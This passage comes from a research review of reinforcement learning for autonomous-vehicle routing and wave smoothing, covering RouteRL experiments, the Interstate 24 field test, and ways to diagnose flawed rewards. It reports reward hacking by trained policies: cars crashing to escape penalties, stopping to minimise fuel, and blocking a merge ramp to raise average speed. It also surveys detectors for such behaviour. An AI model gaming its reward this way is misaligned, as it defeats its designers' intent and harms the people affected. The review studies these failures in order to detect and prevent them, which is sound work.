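Total travel time fell from 27,493.9 to 27,488.8 seconds, a drop of about five seconds across 111 people. The selfish runs had a standard deviation of 15.6 seconds, so the drop could easily be chance. The ten AVs together saved 7.2 seconds, but 7.1 came from one car on a journey of nearly seven minutes. Six of the ten were faster than under the selfish reward, one of them by only 0.03 seconds. The other 101 travellers lost about two seconds between them.

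These results are too small to show that the method works on a real network. The conference version, *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2026), still reports the improvement in Saint-Arnoult, but limits its claim of faster progress towards the optimum to the toy network.

### RouteRL and its six rewards

These experiments used RouteRL, a framework that connects SUMO to a library of learning algorithms. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment. Simulated humans make the same trip every day and learn from their travel times which route to prefer. Once their choices stabilise, AVs replace some of them, keeping the same departure time, destination and driving style. Any change in traffic therefore comes from route choice, not from shorter gaps or smoother braking. Each AV observes which routes earlier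 cars took that day, chooses a route and stays on it.

An AV's reward combines up to four travel times: its own and the averages for AVs, human drivers and everyone. Documentation from COeXISTENCE, the research project behind RouteRL, lists the weights for six types of AV. For example, a selfish AV's reward depends only on its own time, while a social AV's reward gives equal weight to its own time and the average for everyone.

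*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) compared all six in an earlier framework, on the streets of Csömör in Hungary. AVs replaced 377 of the 1,200 human drivers. The table shows the change in travel time after both groups had adapted, so negative values mean faster journeys.

| Reward | What the AV tries to do | AVs | Humans | Everyone |
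|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own journey | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Social | Shorten its own and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own and other AVs' | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Shorten its own, lengthen humans' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Lengthen humans' | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

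Whenever an AV's reward depended on its own journey, the results were almost the same. The AVs crowded onto the fastest routes, and some human drivers moved to slower ones. The social reward barely reduced the harm to humans.

The altruistic AVs were trained to shorten the average journey, but they did worst at it. They made everyone's average journey 7 per cent longer, while selfish AVs made it 1 per cent shorter. This is probably because one car has little effect on an average. Each AV's reward covered the cars that set off within five minutes of it, about 200 on average. If the AV saved a minute, its reward improved by only 0.3 seconds, and other cars' route changes could easily hide that improvement. A marginal-cost reward isolates the car's effect by comparing the same day with and without it.

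Human drivers' reactions could also contribute. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) gives conditions under which altruistic AVs improve, worsen or do not change total travel cost when humans respond selfishly. In Csömör, however, only the AVs were worse off, and human drivers' journeys became slightly shorter, which points to poor learning.

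### How much should an AV care about others?

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of marginal-cost rewards, with 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. The researchers turned 40 per cent of the vehicles into AVs and trained these for 10,000 days, while the human drivers' habits stayed fixed. This time the reward counted the delays in seconds, without the tanh function.

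Selfish AVs shortened their own journey times by 3.7 per cent and lengthened those of human drivers by 1.7 per cent. With a marginal-cost weight of 0.1, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.1 per cent, an improvement several times larger than the variation between runs. The AVs' own time saving grew by only 0.05 percentage points, which is well within that variation.

In theory, a weight of 1 should be best for traffic as a whole, because the reward then includes the AV's entire effect on total travel time, both its own time and the delay it causes. In the experiment, total travel time was higher at 0.2 than at 0.1, and higher still at 0.5. The human drivers did not react, so the most likely cause is the learning. The marginal cost adds up small changes in more than a thousand journeys, so it is probably a noisier signal than the AV's own travel time.

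The reward also requires a lot of computation. Training with about 414 AVs took about 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced this to about 2.5 million by computing the marginal cost only for the 40 per cent of AVs whose choices affected traffic most. This kept about two thirds of the benefit to humans.

This creates a conflict between the AVs. When only the most influential tenth received the social reward, their journeys were 0.2 per cent longer than before AVs arrived, while the selfish AVs' journeys were 4.2 per cent shorter. The owner of an influential car would have good reason to switch back to the selfish reward.

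### Selfishness, failed learning or too little training

If the AVs have reached a bad equilibrium, as in the example with the short cut, the cause is their selfish reward, and better learning would not help. If the algorithm never settles, the traffic can be worse than any equilibrium, and the remedy is a different algorithm or a clearer reward. If training stopped too early, more days of training would be enough.

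These causes are easiest to separate in the toy network, because the researchers could check every combination of choices and rule out selfishness. MAPPO's poor result there seems to come from too little training. With a selfish reward and a few hundred days of training, its AVs averaged 62.0 seconds and the humans 64.4. In the earlier experiment, after 8,000 days, the averages were 57.4 and 51.2, almost the same as with the marginal-cost reward. The marginal-cost reward therefore cut MAPPO's training by thousands of days but did not improve the travel times it eventually reached.

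The algorithms that had not settled after 8,000 days are better evidence of a failure to converge, although no finite run can prove that they never would. Regular traffic may also have made the task too easy. *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) reports that when departure times varied, the AVs failed to reach the optimum on the toy network even after extensive training.

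In *URB*, a set of benchmark tasks built on RouteRL, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) trained AVs with four algorithms for 6,000 days on the real road networks of three towns, with 40 per cent of drivers using AVs. Only one algorithm, QMIX, ever produced AVs that were faster than the drivers they replaced, and only in Saint-Arnoult. Extending QMIX's training to 20,000 days brought no improvement. In every town, AVs that always took the route that is fastest on empty roads did better than the trained ones. This rule ignores congestion, so the trained AVs had clearly missed better choices.

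In the later Ingolstadt experiment, selfish AVs did become faster than the drivers they replaced, so this failure was not inevitable. But that experiment also used a different algorithm, longer training and an estimate of the travel time on every route for each AV, so it does not show which change made the difference. The harm to human drivers shrank there when only the reward changed, which shows that selfishness causes part of it.

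Nobody has checked whether the AVs in Ingolstadt reached an equilibrium, so it is unknown how much of the remaining harm comes from selfishness. Checking would take comparatively little computation. Each of the 414 AVs had three other routes, so testing every possible switch for one day would take about 1,240 simulations. If many AVs could save time by switching, they had not finished learning, and the traffic would not yet show what selfish AVs do.

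## From simulation to a real motorway

Every learned behaviour so far has come from simulated traffic. Older evidence from a hand-written rule, FollowerStopper, shows that holding a steady speed and leaving a gap also works among real drivers. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a circular road with 21 human drivers, in which one car switched to FollowerStopper after waves had formed. The variance of the cars' speeds fell by 50 to 80 per cent and their fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent.

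A motorway is harder, because drivers can overtake an AV or pull into the gap it leaves. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a research group based mainly at American universities, ran learned policies on up to 100 cars at once during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. A computer controlled each car's speed and a human driver steered. The consortium's account of the planning, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, describes the test as the largest mobile traffic control experiment to date.

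### Learning behind a recorded car

The training method came from a smaller trial with four cars in August 2021. *From Sim to Real* (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team first drove an instrumented car along 14.5 kilometres of the motorway and recorded its speed and the gap ahead. They kept 60 westbound drives, 8.8 hours in total, because westbound traffic had far more waves.

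In the simulator, a lead car replays one of these drives exactly. The AV follows it, and 5 to 25 simulated human drivers follow the AV, all in one lane. These drivers use the IDM, with settings that make waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 m/s.

The AV therefore meets real waves, and nobody has to build and calibrate a model of the whole motorway. Unlike on the ring, the AV can't influence the car ahead, which replays its recording whatever the AV does. However, no vehicle in this simulator can overtake or cut in.

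*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later policy trained in the same way. The researchers trained it on 50-second pieces of only four drives, all with waves. Its inputs were the car's recent speeds, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, along with target speeds for the car's current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and a kilometre ahead.

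These targets came from the Speed Planner, a central program that smooths live data on average traffic speeds. The data are about three minutes old and give only one figure for roughly every half mile of road. The policy could also work without the targets. On the test drive with the most waves, it improved fuel economy by 20 per cent with them and 17 per cent without.

### Five versions of the reward

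The consortium wanted the whole motorway to use less fuel per mile. Fuel use per mile is known only at the end of a journey, which makes it hard to learn from, so the researchers rewarded quantities they could compute at every step. Jang and colleagues list five versions of the reward and what the simulated AVs did under each.

| Version | Change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
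| 1 | Penalties for the AV's fuel use and acceleration | AVs crashed to avoid further penalties, and opened large gaps |
| 2 | A bonus for every step, and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and traffic as a whole saved no fuel |
| 3 | Fuel use of the AV and the 24 cars behind it, instead of the AV alone | No crashes or stopping, but the AV kept the largest gap allowed |
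| 4 | A small penalty that grows with the gap | Reasonable gaps |
| 5 (used on the road) | A penalty for departing from the Speed Planner's target | Reasonable gaps |

Cars crashed in the first version because every step carried a penalty, so a car could limit its losses by ending the run early. The bonus in the second version was presumably meant to reward staying on the road, but it may have been too small. With the weights that Lichtlé and colleagues used in 2021, a car outside the gap limits lost 2 points per step and gained only 1, so crashing could still give it a higher total reward.

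Lichtlé and colleagues used a reward of the same form as the second version's for the four cars in 2021, and in simulation their policy reduced the average fuel use of the cars in the line by 10 per cent. This form of reward apparently can produce a good policy but doesn't do so reliably. The third version was also trained on longer runs and gave the AV a memory of its leader's speeds, so the improvement can't be credited to the new fuel term alone.

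### What each term is for

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the weights for a reward close to the fourth version:

$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,[\text{gap outside limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{speed}}$$

$\bar{E}$ is the average rate at which the AV and the 24 cars behind it each burn fuel. Counting the followers matters because an AV can save fuel for itself without helping anyone else, as some AVs did under the second version. The penalty on the AV's acceleration, $a$, is meant to keep its passengers comfortable, and it also discourages driving that wastes fuel.

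The bracket equals 1 when the gap is too short or too long, and 0 otherwise. The lower limit depends on both cars' speeds and is 30 metres when both travel at 30 m/s. The upper limit is 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. Outside these limits, a fixed rule overrides the policy and brakes or accelerates, so the penalty also trains the policy not to rely on this override.

The upper limit prevents the AV from stopping, which both Jang and colleagues and Lichtlé and colleagues say would otherwise be the best way to minimise fuel use. Lichtlé and colleagues add that large gaps encourage other drivers to cut in.

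Lichtlé and colleagues note that using the least fuel is the same as getting the most miles per gallon only if every car covers the same distance. But their training runs last for a fixed time, so a car can score well by stopping. Average speed on the ramp had a similar defect, since it didn't account for journeys that were never completed.

An AV that has to stay within 120 metres of a lead car replaying a real drive must cover nearly the same distance as that car, though it can still fall somewhat short in a 50-second run. If the lead car travels at 10 m/s, an AV that lets its gap grow from 20 to 120 metres covers 400 metres instead of 500.

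This slack may be one reason the AV kept the largest gap allowed under the third version. Another is that large gaps absorb waves, as they did on the ring. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that AVs saved more fuel when the limit was higher, although usually fewer vehicles got through.

The last term lightly penalises needlessly large gaps within the limits. The penalty for a three-second gap is 0.015 per step, less than the 0.02 for accelerating at 1 m/s². The term applies only above 1 m/s, so an almost stationary AV is not penalised, but the 120-metre limit still forces that AV to move.

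### A fuel model without gears

A reward based on fuel also needs a model of how much fuel a car burns. An accurate model of a particular car has jumps where the gearbox changes gear. According to Jang and colleagues, these jumps can make an uneven speed use less fuel in the model than a steady one, and a policy could learn to exploit this. The resulting driving would suit one make of car but disturb other drivers.

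The consortium therefore replaced the jumps with a smooth curve fitted to the detailed model. In the smooth version, driving at a constant speed uses the least fuel under reasonable conditions. This change made the simulator less exact but gave the AV a better incentive. It also meant that the preference for steady driving was partly built into the fuel term.

### Slowing down on a clear road

The policy Lichtlé and colleagues trained had a fault that no term in the reward explains. When the AV was driving fast and the car ahead was more than about 150 metres away, the AV slowly decelerated and the gap grew further.

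In the later stages of training, the penalty had kept the AV within 120 metres of its leader on every drive. The AV no longer trained on longer gaps and gradually lost whatever it had learned about them. Such gaps were common on the road. The car ahead could change lane, or the radar could lose it on a bend and report a distance of 250 metres.

The deceleration earned no reward in the simulator, so it was not reward hacking. The simulator had simply stopped producing the situation. Lichtlé and colleagues corrected it by blending the policy's output with a fixed acceleration of 0.75 m/s². The fixed part has a weight of

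$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{gap}-120)/10}}$$

This is about 5 per cent at 90 metres, half at 120 metres and about 95 per cent at 150 metres, so the learned policy has almost no influence at the distances where it used to slow down. A speed cap and a separate safety rule stop the car from accelerating too far.

With this correction, the four AVs behaved on the motorway much as expected. When the researchers replayed a road test in the simulator, the real and simulated AVs drove at similar speeds, and both kept a gap of roughly three seconds. The AVs therefore still left a large gap in real traffic, as they had in simulation.

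The trial provided less evidence about fuel. Lichtlé and colleagues could not measure savings on the road, so they estimated them by simulating an AV and, for comparison, an ordinary driver behind the recorded traffic. The AV's fuel economy improved by 8 per cent, and that of the cars behind it improved slightly. They had to assume that other drivers would cut in at the same moments in both cases, and there was little congestion that day.

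### What the hundred cars could control

Most of the cars in 2022 were Nissan Rogues. The policy controlled them through their factory adaptive cruise control, choosing a maximum speed and one of three gap settings (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds) rather than setting acceleration directly. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes how the Speed Planner sent each car its target over the mobile phone network.

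The policy now observed only whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, instead of the distance to that car. Jang and colleagues accepted this because it let them use nearly 100 cars instead of a few. The car's own cruise control still measured the distance and was responsible for keeping it safe.

Some of the final behaviour came from rules added after training. In response to drivers' feedback on comfort, the researchers limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second. They also kept the setting between 20 and 73 mph. The policy therefore could not command a stop, whatever it had learned, and the cars stopped only when the traffic ahead did.

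The deployed policy consisted of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. The reason for using two networks appears in the simulated tests, in which 4 per cent of vehicles were AVs. The ranges come from two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Traffic | Low-speed network alone: fuel saved per mile | Change in speed | Both networks: fuel saved per mile | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
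| Bottleneck | 7–8% | +8 to +9% | 3% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 18–23% | −2% | 17–23% | −2% |
| Free flow | 25–29% | −28 to −34% | none | almost none |

In free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network appeared to save the most fuel, but it did so by slowing everyone from 72 mph to about 50. When the second network was used above 60 mph, both the saving and the delay disappeared.

It is unclear why the combined policy saved less fuel than the low-speed network in the bottleneck, because traffic there averaged less than 13 mph and the high-speed network should rarely have taken over. The results also depend heavily on which recorded drive the lead car replays. On another congested drive, Jang and colleagues report a 9.1 per cent improvement in miles per gallon.

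### A week on Interstate 24

On Monday 14 November, more than 80 cars used their ordinary cruise control, while five tested the learned policy. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned policy ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, and on 100 cars on Friday.

Several faults had nothing to do with learning. The policy was supposed to work only on the westbound side, and at first each car judged its direction by whether its latitude was increasing. In standing traffic, small GPS errors could make a stationary car seem to be heading the wrong way, so the check was least reliable in the jams the policy was meant to treat. Later in the week, each car compared its last ten positions with a map instead.

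The central server also failed for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday was the only day the main fleet ran the learned policy without a recorded fault.

### Did the AVs smooth the traffic?

The test took place on a stretch of motorway where traffic is monitored unusually closely. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), a study of learned speed limits on the same motorway, describes 276 cameras mounted on 110-foot poles, covering 4.2 miles of the road. Software turns the video into a record of each vehicle's movements.

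Nobody knows how the same mornings would have gone without the AVs. Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance from the nearest active AV ahead, in 50-metre steps, because traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison between days. They used data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days, and each group had more than 2.5 million data points.

Vehicles close behind an AV had less varied speeds than those further back. They also burned less fuel per second on average, according to a model based on vehicle type, speed, acceleration and road slope.

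The researchers also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered in Friday's data for traffic slower than 23 m/s. The determinant of the variance matrix was 10.23 within 300 metres of an AV and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. Its square root is proportional to the area that the data cover on a graph of speed against acceleration, so that area was about 16 per cent smaller near an AV.

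Wave-smoothing AVs would produce these patterns, but other explanations are possible. Traffic near the AVs was also slower, so lower fuel consumption per second does not establish a saving per mile. A car that burns 10 per cent less fuel per second while travelling 10 per cent slower uses the same amount of fuel per mile. Jang and colleagues do not report the fuel saved per mile on the road.

Grouping cars by their distance behind an AV may also create part of the pattern. The tenth car back is 120 metres behind the AV in a jam with cars 12 metres apart, but 400 metres behind it in flowing traffic with cars 40 metres apart. The groups nearest the AVs would then contain more jammed traffic, with lower speeds and lower fuel use per second, even if the AVs had no effect.

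On Monday morning, more than 80 of the same cars were on the road with ordinary cruise control. Repeating the analysis on the data around them would show how much of the pattern appears without the learned policy. Counting vehicles instead of metres would remove the effect of spacing.

Jang and colleagues compare whole days, but the results are hard to interpret. The only day without the main fleet was also the only one with bad weather. They write that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but the caption to Friday's speed chart gives a higher standard deviation than Tuesday's. They call their findings preliminary and warn that further analysis could change them.

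There were probably also too few AVs to have a large effect. They account for about 1 per cent of the week's data points. That figure includes eastbound traffic and hours when few AVs were out, so their share in the westbound rush hour was higher. Jang and colleagues do not report that share, but they assumed 4 per cent in their simulations.

A longer record of ordinary traffic would make comparisons between days more useful. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush hours recorded by the same cameras in 2024, excluding holidays and days with major disruptions. With a baseline like this from the same season as a test, researchers could compare each AV day with many similar days instead of one wet Tuesday.

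### When other drivers take the gap

A policy trained in one lane never learns what happens when another car pulls in front of it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* tests this with a lane-changing model fitted to data from Interstate 24. At each step, the model gives a probability that a car will cut in, based on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead, and a probability that the car ahead will leave the lane.

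The researchers used the model for testing but not for training. With 4 per cent AVs, lane changes reduced the average improvement in fuel economy over six recorded drives from 11.1 to 9.2 per cent. On one drive with many waves, the improvement fell from 17 to 8 per cent, but on two calmer drives it rose by about 2 percentage points.

Drivers who fill the gaps in front of the AVs do harm, but they also leave less road empty, so more vehicles got through when lane changes were possible. On the drive with the most waves, the AVs still improved fuel economy by 15 per cent, but they reduced the flow of vehicles by 5 per cent.

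Training with lane changes might recover some of the loss. Kreidieh and colleagues, who trained AVs on a single-lane ring, found that adding even rough lane changes made their policies carry over better to multi-lane roads. The AV then has to learn that a gap can suddenly shrink.

The share of AVs also differs between training and use. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier policy for a simulated stretch of Interstate 210 in California, trained with 10 per cent AVs and slow downstream traffic (5 m/s). The policy cut average fuel use by 25 per cent without reducing the flow. It also saved fuel at other AV shares and downstream speeds, although it had trained with only one of each.

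That policy used only its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. This may be why it worked so well, since a rule for following one car need not change much with the number of AVs elsewhere. AVs that control the flow into a bottleneck are more sensitive to their share of traffic.

### Real drivers are less gentle

The simulated human drivers are another weak point. *CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024) compares the accelerations of IDM drivers with 172,000 accelerations recorded by the cameras on Interstate 24. The simulated drivers mostly accelerated or braked at no more than 0.5 m/s². Real drivers often did so harder, in some cases at up to 3 m/s².

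Some of the difference may come from the cameras, because small errors in a car's measured position become large errors in its acceleration. The IDM settings matter too. Poudel and colleagues gave their drivers a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², compared with 1.3 m/s² in the simulations for Interstate 24.

They then returned to the ring and tested several learned policies among simulated drivers who behaved more like the recorded ones. When cars were close together, a small neural network trained on the recordings set each driver's acceleration. When they were farther apart, the program drew accelerations at random to match realistic variation. The tests ran for 30 minutes of simulated time, with AVs making up 5 per cent of traffic.

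One of the policies was their reproduction of the single-AV policy by Wu and colleagues, which removes the waves among IDM drivers. Among the rougher drivers, the average speed of traffic varied more under this policy than under the other learned policies. Its standard deviation was 1.35 m/s, which is large for a ring where even the fastest policy averaged only 3.95 m/s.

Poudel and colleagues designed the competing policies themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution. The sensitivity is still plausible, because an AV among gentle drivers can clear the waves once and then keep a short gap. Real drivers keep starting new waves, so the AV continues to need room in front of it.

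## How to tell a flawed objective from real traffic structure

A car that stops and lets a queue form behind it may be working as a ramp meter, exploiting a bad reward, or stuck because its training failed, and these can all look the same. Researchers first have to notice that something may be wrong, then change one part of the experiment at a time to find the cause. The checks that take the least effort need only records of past runs or pencil and paper, so it makes sense to do them before retraining.

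### Measuring what the policy was not trained on

A policy that exploits its reward scores well on that reward, so researchers need measures that were not used in training. On a shared road, these include the longest wait, the number of vehicles waiting to enter, and the delay for each group of travellers, such as ramp and motorway drivers. When AVs blocked the ramp, average speed rose, but measuring the ramp drivers' delay separately would have exposed the problem. The blocking also appeared suddenly as the neural networks grew, so researchers need to repeat the measurements for every new network size.

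An average can also mislead if it leaves out some vehicles. In the open-road simulations by Yan and colleagues, the simulation drops a vehicle if its entry lane is full. Outflow is still a reliable measure there, because a dropped vehicle never counts as having left the road. But the average delay of the cars on the road would be too low, because it would omit the dropped vehicles.

If one group does much worse than it did among human drivers, the cause could be a flawed objective, a conflict of interest or failed training. If no group does worse, the behaviour could still be a simulator artefact. For example, the AV that flashes its turn signal speeds up traffic in the simulation, so measuring delays would not reveal a problem.

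A method from Liu and colleagues can help researchers choose what to measure. In one version, the designer lists features that might matter, such as speed, commute time and acceleration. The method then finds the weights that make the policy score worst while still fitting the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true objective. A large weight on commute time would be a reason to examine the ramp. But the method can't reveal a harm that none of the listed features capture.

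Time-space diagrams show behaviour that averages hide, such as whether an AV on the ramp is blocking traffic or metering it. A blocking AV's line goes flat and stays flat. A metering AV's line also goes flat, but it then climbs again, followed by the lines of a group of other vehicles. Each lane needs its own diagram, because waves can fade in one lane and continue in the next.

Yan and colleagues also marked the turn signal as vertical strips on their two-lane diagrams. The strips appear both for the AV that calmed the inner lane and for the one that did not, so the diagrams show the odd behaviour but do not establish that it has any effect.

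### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could pick out bad policies without access to the true reward. The program starts from a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. It scores another policy in four steps:

1. Run the policy under test five times, for 270 simulation steps each.
2. Every ten steps, take the AV's current situation and work out how likely each policy is to choose each possible acceleration.
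3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, using the Hellinger distance or a similar measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both are zero when the policies would act identically.
4. Combine the distances into one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

A high score is a warning that a policy may be problematic. To check these warnings, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out the ambiguous ones.

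They rated the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector reaches 100 per cent, and guessing gives 50.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
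| Merge, average speed as proxy | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, misweighted reward | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The first row is the task with the blocked ramp, where both mean-distance detectors scored close to chance. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

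The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies, which gives 27 possible pairs, so 88.9 per cent means the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly. A random ranking would do at least that well about 3 per cent of the time. The range detector's 71.4 per cent on the merge is even weaker evidence, since a random ranking would match it about 6 per cent of the time. The contrast between the two tasks is some evidence that the blocked ramp is harder to detect, but there are too few policies to measure reliably how much harder.

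### Why the detectors missed the blocked ramp

Pan and colleagues do not explain the low scores, but the method has weaknesses that would produce them. It measures how much a policy differs from a trusted one, whether or not the difference is harmful. The trusted policy for this task was a network with four hidden units that performed only moderately well. A larger network that merges more smoothly would also differ from it, perhaps by as much as one that blocks the ramp.

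A mean can also obscure a brief but decisive difference. A 270-step run has 27 comparisons. If a policy matches the trusted one in 24 of them and differs by 0.9 in the other three, its mean difference is 0.1 and its range is 0.9. A policy that differs by 0.2 every time has a higher mean, 0.2, but a range of zero. The range detector did better on the blocked ramp, which fits this explanation.

Once the AV has stopped, the detector compares the policies in a situation that may have been rare in the trusted policy's training, so the trusted policy's output there could be almost any acceleration. Gentle and hard braking also have the same effect on a stationary car, but the detector counts them as different actions.

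A penalty on unusual actions prevented the blocked ramp when Laidlaw and colleagues used it in training. Such a penalty can work even if it suppresses harmless differences along with harmful ones, but a detector has to tell them apart. Their baseline also imitated human driving, unlike the four-unit network. For detection, comparing how long each policy leaves cars standing on the ramp would probably work much better than comparing accelerations.

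*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested broader automatic detectors, covering six kinds of reward hacking, on 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of the cases, and 78.4 per cent of their warnings were correct. The share of correct warnings depends on how common hacking is. If half of the test episodes involved hacking, only about one warning in six would be correct when the same detectors were used on episodes with a hacking rate of 5 per cent.

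*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) detects abnormal driving using a reward inferred from examples of expert driving, which reduces the need for labelled anomalies. Such a detector could well flag an AV that holds back at a bottleneck, because few human drivers do that, even though this helps traffic. A warning from any of these methods is therefore a reason to investigate what caused the behaviour.

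### Checking the reward on paper

Some flaws are visible in the reward before anyone trains a policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

1. **Hints about how to drive.** The reward should measure results, such as arriving safely, and not encourage a method, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Adding such hints is called reward shaping, and it can change which policy is best.
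2. **Wrong ranking.** If nearly everyone would prefer one journey to another, the reward should give it the higher total.
3. **Too much risk.** The reward should not favour driving when the risk of a crash is higher than people would accept.
4. **Loopholes.** If a trained policy does something undesirable, check whether the reward encourages it.
5. **Missing results.** The reward is indifferent to anything it leaves out.
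6. **Double counting.** Two terms may measure the same result.
7. **Trial and error.** Designers may have adjusted the reward until one algorithm behaved well, with unknown effects elsewhere.
8. **Incomplete description.** Details such as when a run ends may be missing.

An invented reward shows how the third check works. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 200 for a crash. A successful trip earns 100 points, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − 200 = −150, and staying parked earns zero. If $p$ is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

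$$100p - 150(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. That is 1.5 successful trips for every crash, or one crash every 20 kilometres. This reward therefore favours a car that crashes every 21 kilometres over one that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, ten of them in detail. They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping. Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison between crashing halfway and staying parked, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

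One defence of these rewards is that a heavy crash penalty teaches an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also asked how the researchers had designed their rewards, and all eight groups that replied had used trial and error. The survey dates from 2021, so practice may have improved since.

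The second check would have caught the blocked ramp, because average speed ranks it above a successful merge, but only if the designer had thought to compare the two. For rewards that cover a whole road, a useful habit would be to compare normal traffic with traffic in which one stream has stopped completely.

The loophole check also works after training. Researchers can take a run with the suspicious behaviour, change as little as possible to remove it, and calculate the reward for both versions. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. A lower score may mean that the policy learned badly.

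### Changing the reward and retraining

Calculating rewards for a few runs can miss behaviour that training would produce, so the next step is to correct the reward and train again with the same road, other drivers and training method. If the behaviour goes away, the old reward was at least part of the cause. If it stays, the reward is probably not the cause, unless the new one has the same flaw.

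The ramp blockage disappeared when the reward changed, but the AV on the single-lane ring removed the waves with or without an acceleration penalty. On the figure-eight track, earlier researchers had rewarded cars for approaching a hand-picked speed. An AV rewarded only for the average speed of all vehicles still learned to lead the others in a line.

When changing a reward, it is easy to change something else unintentionally. The third reward for Interstate 24, for example, came with longer training runs. A new reward may also be on a different scale, which can affect how well an algorithm learns. Repeat runs matter too, since Vinitsky and colleagues' runs at the bottleneck ended very differently from one another, although Yan and colleagues saw little variation between theirs.

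A related experiment compares rewarding each car for its own result with rewarding it for everyone's. If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, as on the single-lane ring, individual and collective interests probably align. If the traffic as a whole does worse under the individual reward, the interests may conflict, or the individual reward may leave out part of the traffic, as on the two-lane ring.

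The comparison can mislead when the shared reward is harder to learn from, as it probably was for the altruistic cars in Csömör. A more direct test for a conflict of interest is to retrain one car while keeping the other cars' policies fixed. There is a conflict if that car can do better by making the others worse off, but if it can do better in a way that also helps the others, the original policy was not fully trained.

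### Removing the suspect action

To test whether a particular action causes an effect, researchers can run the trained policy with that action disabled. If the effect disappears, the action was necessary for it. If nothing changes, the action may be a by-product of training. Yan and colleagues do not report this test for the flashing turn signal.

Retraining with the action disabled instead tests whether the policy can find another way to earn the same reward. An AV barred from stopping on the ramp could learn to crawl at the lowest speed allowed. The reward would still be flawed, even though the AV no longer stopped.

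On a busy road it may be unclear which car to change. *CounterScene* (2026) describes a method for creating dangerous test scenes. The method identifies the one road user whose behaviour matters most to safety, removes that road user's safety margins, and lets the rest of the traffic respond. A similar search could look for the one car whose movement would clear a queue, though *CounterScene* deals only with safety.

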